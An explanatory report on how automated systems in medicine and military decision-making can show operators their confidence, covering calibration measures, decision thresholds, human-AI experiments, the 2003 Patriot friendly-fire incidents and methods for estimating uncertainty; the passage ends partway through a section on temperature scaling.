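# Showing operators how confident an automated system is: uncertainty displays in medicine and military decision-making

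## What a system's confidence is and why operators need it

An uncertainty display is the part of an automated system's output that shows how likely the output is to be wrong. For example, hurricane forecasters draw a "cone of uncertainty" around the most likely point of landfall to show where else the storm may reach, and officials use it to plan evacuations. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) compared most recent medical machine-learning systems to a hurricane forecast that gives only the most likely landfall, without the cone. Any software that advises a person who must then act can lack this information, and this report calls that person the operator.

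A radiologist on a night shift opens a head scan that a program has labelled "bleed", and an air defence operator watches a radar track labelled "hostile". The radiologist cannot tell whether the program put the chance of a bleed at 99%, or put it at 20% and flagged the scan as a precaution. The air defence operator cannot tell whether the track closely fits the profile of an enemy missile or only just meets the criteria. Neither knows whether the case resembles the cases the designers used to build the system or is new to it.

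### The basic terms

*Confidence* is the system's stated probability that its output is right in the case at hand. *Overall reliability* is the share of all cases in which the system is right. The two can differ widely. Suppose a bleed detector processes 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a bleed. It flags 80 scans, 40 of them correctly, and misses 10 bleeds among the other 920. It is right on 950 scans, so its overall reliability is 95%. But only half of its flags are correct, and a radiologist who had heard "95% reliable" would probably trust a flag far too much.

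Suppose the detector gives forty of its flags a confidence of 80% and the other forty a confidence of 20%. If 32 of the first group and 8 of the second turn out to be bleeds, the detector has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Discrimination* is how well the figures separate the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. A detector can have either quality without the other. If it gave all 80 flags a confidence of 50%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 80 are bleeds, but the figures wouldn't help the radiologist tell one flag from another. If it gave the first forty 99% and the other forty 90%, it would discriminate as well as before, but the figures would be much too high. Statisticians have numerical measures for both qualities.

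A confidence of 60% can have different causes. The scan may be of a familiar kind but show a faint smudge that could be blood or calcium, in an image too poor to tell which. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance or noise in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Or the scan may come from a new type of machine, or from a patient group absent from the training data. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data of the right kind. A common source of epistemic uncertainty is *dataset shift*, a difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it is later used on.

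The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. Kompa and colleagues class measurement noise as aleatoric, but Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, give a noisy image as an example of high epistemic uncertainty because it looks unlike the training images. They also report that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" for epistemic uncertainty, and "chance" or "probability" for aleatoric uncertainty. Labelling a probability "confidence" could therefore confuse operators about which kind is meant.

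Kompa and colleagues use a small example to show that a single probability doesn't tell a doctor how uncertain the estimate is. They drew 1,000 random resamples from a public set of heart-disease records and fitted a logistic regression (a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) to each, producing 1,000 risk estimates for each of two patients. On the full data, the two patients' estimated risks were 55% and 65%, which a doctor might treat as much the same. Across the resamples, the first patient's estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points and the second patient's 15.3. They would flag the second patient for more information before anyone makes a decision. The spread covers only part of the epistemic uncertainty, because all the models were of the same type and drew on the same records. They could all be wrong at a clinic where the disease follows a different pattern.

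The remaining terms describe what the operator does. Accepting correct advice is a *correct acceptance* (some studies call it a hit), and rejecting wrong advice is a *correct rejection*. Accepting wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*. Suppose a radiologist judges the 80 flags without using the scans. If the flags carry no figures, accepting them all yields 40 correct acceptances and 40 cases of over-reliance. With the calibrated figures, a radiologist who accepted the flags at 80% and rejected those at 20% would be right 64 times out of 80. This radiologist would also dismiss eight real bleeds, so in practice the low flags should get a second look. Experiments show that real operators follow such figures less consistently than this.

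### Medicine

Physicians often ask a colleague about an unusual case. Kompa and colleagues argue that medical software needs an equivalent, an "I don't know" output, after which a human expert reviews the case or someone orders another test. They checked four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016. None could abstain, and the papers on them did not report calibration.

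Suppose a correct answer carries a penalty of 0, a wrong answer a penalty of 1, and an abstention a penalty α somewhere between. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so abstaining is better whenever 1 − *p* exceeds α. With α at 0.1, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. Withholding advice in this way, or passing the case to a human, is called *deferral*. The rule depends on calibration, because a model with 95% confidence that is right only 70% of the time will answer when it should abstain. Kompa and colleagues also expect that reporting uncertainty honestly would help clinicians trust these tools, but their article is an argument with illustrations and includes no trial of that idea.

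Clinicians were still making this complaint five years later. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) held interviews and focus groups with 11 physicians at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium. One radiologist, identified as D7, said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Other physicians brought up false positives and clinically ambiguous cases, where such an admission would be most useful. Another radiologist worried about carrying the final responsibility for a system that doctors can neither modify nor audit. Eleven physicians at one hospital are too few to show how common the complaint is.

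*Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes radiologists at another hospital who wanted a model to grade the risk of thymic epithelial tumours, a rare group of growths in the chest, from CT images. Their colleagues built one from more than ten years of the hospital's data. The radiologists mainly wanted to know how sure they could be of a prediction for a new patient, given that nobody could enlarge the dataset. Knowing the model's overall reliability would not answer this question, which is about epistemic uncertainty.

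A percentage doesn't always tell an operator how far to trust a system's output. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of skin-cancer software, notes that most current tools give either a label or a probability, without indicating how reliable it is. Poor images, uncommon lesions and unfamiliar cameras can all produce a figure that looks much more reliable than it is. A dermatologist who sees "malignant, 94%" may therefore be hardly better off than one who sees only "malignant".

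### Air defence and targeting

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer classifies each object its radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, on the night of 22–23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. It was actually the Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men on board. The investigators found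 that the computer's criteria for this class of missile were very broad, because they had to cover types from all over the world, and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre traces the loss to a false ballistic-missile track. The battery's launchers were on standby and its computer was in automatic mode, so an order to bring the launchers to readiness caused the battery to fire.

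*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, but the war brought only nine engagements with ballistic missiles over about thirty days, along with some 41,000 coalition sorties. With so many friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, a good share of "missile" symbols will be wrong even if the system rarely misclassifies an aircraft, for the same reason that half the flags from a 95%-reliable bleed detector are wrong. The Board asked for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

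The Ministry of Defence's summary mentions the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen but no measure of how well the track fitted it. The public record does not show whether the computer calculated such a measure. A confidence figure might not have saved the Tornado, because a figure computed from the same broad criteria might well have been high. The crew also lacked the friendly reply and, because their communications equipment was still in transit, the wider picture of the airspace.

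Software now also helps to choose targets on the ground, at a much faster pace. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, has sped up American operations in Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days of the war, an average of about one every four minutes. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target, because many people work at once. Maven has relied mainly on computer vision models, which recognise objects in images and can give a confidence figure with their outputs.

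The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing in Washington on artificial intelligence in the military on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice listed the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control. This matters for displays because a person who approves a label with no time to check it and no indication of how uncertain it is adds little to the software's output. None of the witnesses represented the armed forces or a maker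 of targeting software, so the hearing was a poor source of evidence about what operators see.

Public sources elsewhere do not fill the gap. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, press reports linked AI systems to the operation. According to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the US Defense Department had issued no official statement by mid-July, and AI had not necessarily created the faulty intelligence behind the strike. It is not publicly known what confidence information, if any, the people who approved the target saw on their screens. When pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If so, nobody is likely to reconstruct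 what confidence figure an operator saw.

In the absence of real screens, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, presents a fictional one. An analyst has three minutes to review a man's "risk score" of seven out of ten, and the system classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the enemy force. The story isn't evidence about any actual army, but it illustrates how a real display could mislead. A hurried reader may take seven out of ten for a 70% chance that he is a fighter, but the score is only a position on a scale unless someone has counted how many people with that score turned out to be fighters.

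### How the two fields differ

Much of the research on confidence displays comes from either medicine or the military and is applied in the other, so the differences between the two fields matter. One difference is how much time operators have. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide. Emergency medicine can be nearly as hurried, but a doctor with a doubtful result can often order another scan or call a colleague, and a display that prompts the doctor to do so is useful. An air defence crew under attack may not be able to do either, so a doubtful figure helps them only if they can wait a few more seconds, as was apparently possible over Kuwait.

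Medicine and the military also differ in how easily they can discover errors. Surgery, a biopsy or a later scan often reveals whether a flag was right, although patients who are not followed up are not counted. A hospital can compare these outcomes with the system's stated confidence. After a military strike, there may be no survivors to reveal a mistake. The Patriot errors came to light because the victims were on the same side and their commanders knew they were missing. Tomsett and colleagues add that an analyst in a military coalition may be using a partner's software for the first time, and so has had no chance to learn where it tends to fail. They conclude that the operator has to judge quickly how far to trust each output, and that the software should provide both an explanation and an estimate of its uncertainty to support that judgment.

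Military operators face an enemy with reason to make the software fail, a problem radiologists rarely have. Tomsett and colleagues give an invented example, which they admit is simplified, of a program that identifies types of enemy vehicle from camera images. In one case, the explanation shows that the program relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so discounts the answer. In another case, the enemy has introduced a new pattern. The program reports high epistemic uncertainty because the image is so unlike its training data, and the analyst knows to set the label aside. An explanation alone might have been meaningless for such an image. The example assumes that the program reports high uncertainty when it processes an unfamiliar image. If an adversary finds an image that the program classifies wrongly with high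 confidence, the display helps to deceive the analyst.

The fields differ less in data quality. Tomsett and colleagues expect coalition forces to start an operation with models trained on earlier ones. They expect the forces to gather plenty of new data but have little time to clean or label it while the situation keeps changing. Discussing plans to move autonomous targeting from the confined setting of air defence into cities, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that trained software does not behave predictably under conditions outside its training. Medicine usually has cleaner records and more time to collect them, but the hospital with the thymic tumours still had too few cases after a decade. Tomsett and colleagues also apply their argument to radiology, where a model will have gaps in its training whenever a hospital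 uses it on patients unlike those it was trained on.

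## Deciding whether showing confidence can improve the decision

A confidence display is worth building only if it sometimes improves what the operator does. Designers can check much of this with arithmetic before designing the display.

### The decision threshold

A doctor has to decide whether to act on a possible bleed. Acting when there is no bleed is a false alarm, with a cost *F*. Failing to act on a real bleed is a miss, with a cost *M*. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of a bleed is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

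*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

Now suppose the screen shows "No bleed, 85% confident". That leaves a 15% chance of a bleed, which is above the threshold, so the doctor should act even though there is probably no bleed. A label with a confidence figure tends to hide this difference between the most probable answer and the best action.

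The threshold also determines which differences in confidence matter. At a threshold of 10%, the doctor should act whether the chance of a bleed is 40% or 90%, so a display that separates those two cases doesn't change the decision, but one that separates 4% from 15% does. If the harms of a wrong decision are the same for every patient and the doctor has no other evidence, the software can flag every scan above 10% without showing a figure. The figure becomes useful when the harms vary (treatment may be riskier for a frail patient) or when the doctor has other evidence to combine with it.

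Showing confidence is also useful when the operator has a third option. Suppose a further scan would settle the question but carries a loss of 0.3. Ordering it is better than dismissing the case when 9*p* is above 0.3, and better than treating at once when 1 − *p* is above 0.3. The doctor should therefore dismiss cases where *p* is below about 3%, treat those where it is above 70%, and order the scan for the rest.

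People rarely write down how bad they consider each error, but their behaviour can reveal it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that radiologists gave for conditions on chest X-rays with their recommendations on whether to treat or follow up. The median radiologist behaved as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of one third, compared with one half if the two errors were equally bad. An air defence crew's threshold would normally be higher than the radiologist's, since a false alarm can kill a friendly aircrew.

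### When overriding pays

Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases when its confidence is high and 65% when its confidence is low, and half of all cases fall into each group. Overall, it is right 80% of the time. An operator working alone is right 75% of the time in both groups. If the operator follows the system's advice when its confidence is high and uses their own judgement when it is low, they will be right 85% of the time, which is better than either the system or the operator alone.

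The result depends on how accurate the operator is on the low-confidence half of cases. An operator who is right only 60% of the time on those cases makes decisions worse by overriding the advice, because the advice, though poor, is still right more often than the operator.

| What the operator does | High-confidence half | Low-confidence half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 95% | 65% | 80% |
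| Overrides low-confidence advice and is right 75% of the time there | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Overrides low-confidence advice and is right 60% of the time there | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Overrides low-confidence advice only where they have extra information | 95% | 71% | 83% |

The last row is a more hopeful version of the 60% operator. In a quarter of the low-confidence cases this person has some extra information, such as the patient's history, and is right 90% of the time. In the rest they are guessing, and are right half the time. Their average is still 60%, but if they override only in that quarter and follow the system elsewhere, the total rises to 83%. (This assumes that the system is right 65% of the time in both groups.)

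So a display helps only if the operator knows something the system does not, or can find it out. The operator using the display must also be more accurate than the system alone, not just more accurate than the operator alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that many experiments report a benefit from AI advice because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have done well by always accepting it. In the example above, an operator whose accuracy rises from 75% alone to 77.5% with the display seems to have gained from it, but would have reached 80% by following every piece of advice.

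A system's difficult cases are often difficult for people too. In *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, a study of software to support brain-tumour surgery, the cases that the model got wrong with the least confidence were about as hard for the human expert as for the model. This is expected when the uncertainty is aleatoric, since a blurred scan is hard for anyone to read. Showing confidence is more likely to help when the uncertainty is epistemic, because a radiologist may have no trouble with a scan from a machine that is new to the software.

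### A test on people with little to add

For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They predicted whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and education. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, first alone and then with help from a model. Participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

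Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated. They also picked equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, to include many doubtful ones. This selection lowered the model's accuracy to 75%, from 84% on ordinary test data. On their own, the participants averaged 65%.

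When people couldn't see the model's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the figure made them switch much more often when confidence was above 80% and, if anything, slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its answer. The display therefore affected people's trust as its designers intended, but it made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final decisions.

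Zhang and colleagues think this is because the participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. People seldom disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so trusting it more changed few decisions. When its confidence was low, their own judgement, like that of the 60% operator, was still no better than the model's.

Half of the participants had information that the model lacked. Their model ignored marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and they knew this. Having the extra information made no significant difference to how far they trusted the model or how much they gained from the display. But the model was still 83% accurate on test data without marital status, so the missing fact would have corrected few of its errors. To improve the decision, an operator's extra information has to bear on the cases that the system gets wrong.

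The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Its participants were also amateurs at the task, and experts might contribute more.

### A test on radiologists

In a much larger experiment with such experts, Agarwal and colleagues hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Some readings came with an AI program's probability for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), some with both and some with neither. The program used only the image. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

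The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When they could see its probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18.3%, but their average error did not fall significantly. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, so radiologists do have useful information that the program lacks. Judging by the previous examples, combining that information with the program's probabilities should have made their estimates more accurate.

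The average was flat because the AI probabilities improved some readings and worsened others. Readings improved when the probability was close to zero, meaning the program was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was in the middle of the range, where the program was unsure. A perfectly rational reader would never do worse on average with more information, so the researchers looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI probabilities with their own judgment.

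They worked in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and an ideal reasoner multiplies these odds by the strength of any new evidence. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted is:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the program's evidence far too little weight relative to their own reading. If a radiologist starts with a probability of 20% and receives independent evidence that is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent, the correct probability is 69% (odds of 9 to 4). With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 34%.

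Underweighting wastes some of the benefit, but the harm comes from a second mistake, treating the program's probability as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same image. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an image estimates a 60% chance that the patient has it. The program usually gives about 70% to images with such a shadow, but it gives this one 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition because it is above the 10% base rate. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, and 30% is low for an image with that shadow, so it should lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent raises it instead.

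The researchers calculated that readers who made this mistake would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments. In those cases, showing the AI probabilities raised the average error by 0.042, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). The error fell by 0.095 in another 25.1%, where the theory predicted a benefit, and rose by 0.032 in the remaining 52.4%. Across all the assessments, these changes roughly cancel out.

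This is stronger evidence than the census experiment about how professionals behave, but less direct evidence about confidence displays. Agarwal and colleagues compared AI probabilities with no AI output, never with a bare label such as "opacity present", so their results don't show whether the number itself helped or hurt. The results also varied among the radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the program's help.

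*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI. Showing the AI's confidence did not reliably improve performance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* and suspect that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and never revealed the right answers. The ten studies that did reveal them had somewhat better results, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies varied this feedback experimentally. In the census experiment, the confidence figure did not make participants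 more accurate even though they learned the right answer after every case.

### Alternatives to a display

If operators are likely to misuse a confidence figure, the designer can hide it and let the software act on it. One way is deferral, in which the system passes some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide X-rays with a possible lung opacity between the program alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the program's help, valuing radiologist time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the program should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the program's probabilities.

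Dutch researchers tested a similar division on 41,469 past breast-screening examinations, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They used half of the examinations to set the cut-offs and half to test them. The software's results counted as certain for 38% of the examinations, and its decisions on these stood. Two radiologists read each of the rest, as is standard in the Netherlands. This division reduced the radiologists' workload but barely changed cancer detection (6.6 per 1,000 against 6.7) or recalls for further tests (23.6 per 1,000 against 23.9). Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, and about 19% of the women recalled would have been recalled before any radiologist looked at their images.

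That was a reconstruction from old records, but related schemes have been used in live screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Screening with the score found one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut reading work by 44.3%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a bolder scheme in which nobody read the two-thirds of examinations that the software classed as low risk. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. Both schemes sorted women by their risk of cancer, not by how confident the software was in its answer.

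Deferral depends on a threshold, and a threshold that suits one clinic may fail in another. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers connected Google's mammography software to 12 British screening sites, found a dataset shift and had to reset the threshold. Deferral also requires someone with time to take the case. A screening service can plan for this, but an air defence crew may have no one free.

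A second alternative is suppression, in which the operator handles every case and the system withholds advice that is likely to be poor. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency-department records from two American hospitals. A separate "auditor" model hid predictions that it rated as probably wrong or highly uncertain. The simulated clinicians accepted every warning about elderly or complicated patients and 20% of other warnings, but never accepted advice that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

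Whether hiding uncertain predictions helped depended on who was better at the task, the clinicians or the model. Brown and colleagues measured discrimination on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At one hospital, the clinicians' own decisions about whom to discharge scored 0.905 and the model's predictions scored 0.814. Showing clinicians every prediction lowered their score to 0.814, while hiding the uncertain ones raised it to 0.914. In triage at the same hospital, the model scored 0.868 and the clinicians 0.772. Showing every prediction raised the clinicians' score to 0.796, but hiding the uncertain ones removed between half and nearly all of that small gain, leaving scores between 0.773 and 0.784.

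Real clinicians might respond differently from simulated ones. Brown and colleagues warn that people who see predictions only some of the time may start to ignore them. Others may learn that the system hides its bad advice and then trust any advice it shows. An operator of a system that warns of danger could also mistake the absence of a warning for a sign of safety.

A third arrangement relies on the operator's uncertainty instead of the system's. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) had four junior radiologists in Iran read 300 examinations each. The radiologists recorded an opinion, saw the software's marks and its risk score from 0 to 100, and could then revise their opinion. They could also label a case as uncertain. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the software had decided the uncertain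 cases and the radiologists' revised opinions had been used for the rest.

Under this rule, the share of cancers caught rose from 54.8% to 70.5%, and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared rose from 83.6% to 91.1%. (The 91.1% is listed under this rule in the results table but under a different one in the abstract.) Letting the radiologists revise their opinions instead produced 59.0% and 82.4%. The size of the improvement depends on how "uncertain" answers are counted. With a scoring method that took these answers into account, the unaided radiologists already caught 67.3% of cancers, and the rise to 70.5% was not statistically significant. The study also left out cases that senior experts had classed as "probably benign", which are among those where real doubt is most common.

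### Questions to answer before building a display

1. What can the operator do differently, and at what probability should they do it? The people responsible for the decisions need to estimate the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a delay. If the system's probabilities seldom fall on different sides of a threshold, a display will seldom matter.

2. How often are operators right, without help, in the cases where the system's confidence is low? A design team can find out by giving operators past cases with known outcomes and sorting their answers by the system's confidence. The figure to beat is the system's accuracy in those same cases.

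3. What do operators know, or what could they find out, that the system's developers did not give it? The team should check that this information corrects some of the system's actual errors and that operators have time to use it. They should also ask how much of an operator's judgement comes from the same image or sensor as the system's.

4. Would a fixed rule do better? Before choosing deferral, the team needs to know who will take the deferred cases. Before choosing suppression, they need to know what operators will make of the silence.

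5. Is the system's confidence well calibrated on the kinds of cases it will meet in use? All the calculations above assume that it is. If the software gives a 15% risk as 5%, a doctor who applies the 10% threshold perfectly will send the patient home.

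## Measuring the system's confidence

Most classifiers produce a number that looks like a probability, but it is often too high. Before showing it to an operator, designers need to compare it with how often the system is right, and they usually need to correct it.

### Where the figure comes from

A neural network that sorts images into classes gives each class a raw score, or *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of class *i*, its number is:

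*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a model gives a head scan a logit of 4 for "bleed" and 1 for "no bleed", the softmax formula converts these to a 95% probability of "bleed". The formula doesn't ensure that 95% of scans with that score show a bleed.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that large networks of the time were usually overconfident. When sorting small photographs into 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. Guo and colleagues proposed a likely but unproven explanation. Training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability, so a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. The high confidence carries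 over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

Designers can train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and average their outputs. This *ensemble* depends less on any one network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method as a way to estimate uncertainty. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. Kompa and colleagues used the same principle when they ran a thousand regressions on resampled heart records.

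Ensembles roughly approximate a Bayesian calculation, which would average the predictions of every model that fits the data, counting the more plausible models more heavily. Bayesian neural networks approximate it more directly by giving each internal weight a range of values instead of one. Fan (2025) notes in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* that these networks often require retraining from scratch and a lot of computation. *Monte Carlo dropout* takes less computation. The software runs the same case through one network many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

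Researchers often split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) gives the usual formula, which uses *entropy*. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0, when a model is certain, to 1, when it gives each answer 50%:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement

The average entropy is usually called "aleatoric" uncertainty, and the disagreement is called "epistemic" uncertainty. If two networks both give a 50% chance of a bleed, the total uncertainty of 1 bit is all aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average probability is still 50%, but the total is all epistemic. An operator who saw only the average probability couldn't tell the two cases apart.

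The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, especially for a case unlike anything in their training data. Some methods therefore measure how far a new case lies from that data. Fan describes one in which the software tries to reconstruct the input and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Converting such a distance into a probability of error requires measuring how often the system is wrong at each distance.

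Language models allow other ways to measure confidence because they can answer in free text. Developers with access to a model's internals can read the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers match, the confidence is 85%.

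*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on eight open models that answer questions about medical images. Even with 20 repeated answers per question, every model was overconfident. The most overconfident model averaged 94% confidence and was right 60.5% of the time, while the least overconfident averaged 81% and was right 62% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and telling the models to reason step by step made little difference. Agreement across answers was better calibrated than stated confidence, but it requires running the model 20 times per question.

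### Scoring calibration and discrimination

The system in the earlier table gets 95 of the first 100 cases right and 65 of the second 100. Three confidence displays could accompany its advice. Display A always shows 80%, Display B shows 95% for the first 100 cases and 65% for the second, and Display C shows 99% for the first 100 and 90% for the second.

| Display | Confidence shown, first and second half | Expected calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) | Brier score |
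|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 95%, 65% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.1375 |
| C | 99%, 90% | 0.145 | 0.73 | 0.170 |

To check calibration, an analyst sorts the cases into groups, or *bins*, by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A graph of the two is a *reliability diagram*, and a perfectly calibrated system follows its diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

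ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Display C is 4 points too high in one half and 25 points too high in the other, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.145. Displays A and B both have an ECE of 0.

A common measure of discrimination is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case the system got right has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen case it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Display A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. B and C both score 0.73, because they put the cases in the same order and the AUROC depends only on that order.

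The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. A correct answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the score splits into parts. A system that is right 80% of the time starts from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160, which is Display A's score. Display B separates the two halves correctly, which lowers its score by 0.0225 to 0.1375. Display C gets the same reduction, but its inflated figures add 0.032, so it scores worse than the uninformative A. C is still easier to fix than A because its figures are already in the right order.

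*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four answers and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best two scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, these figures don't measure calibration alone. The questions also had little to do with medicine, and a quarter of them had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

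### Correcting the figure

The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

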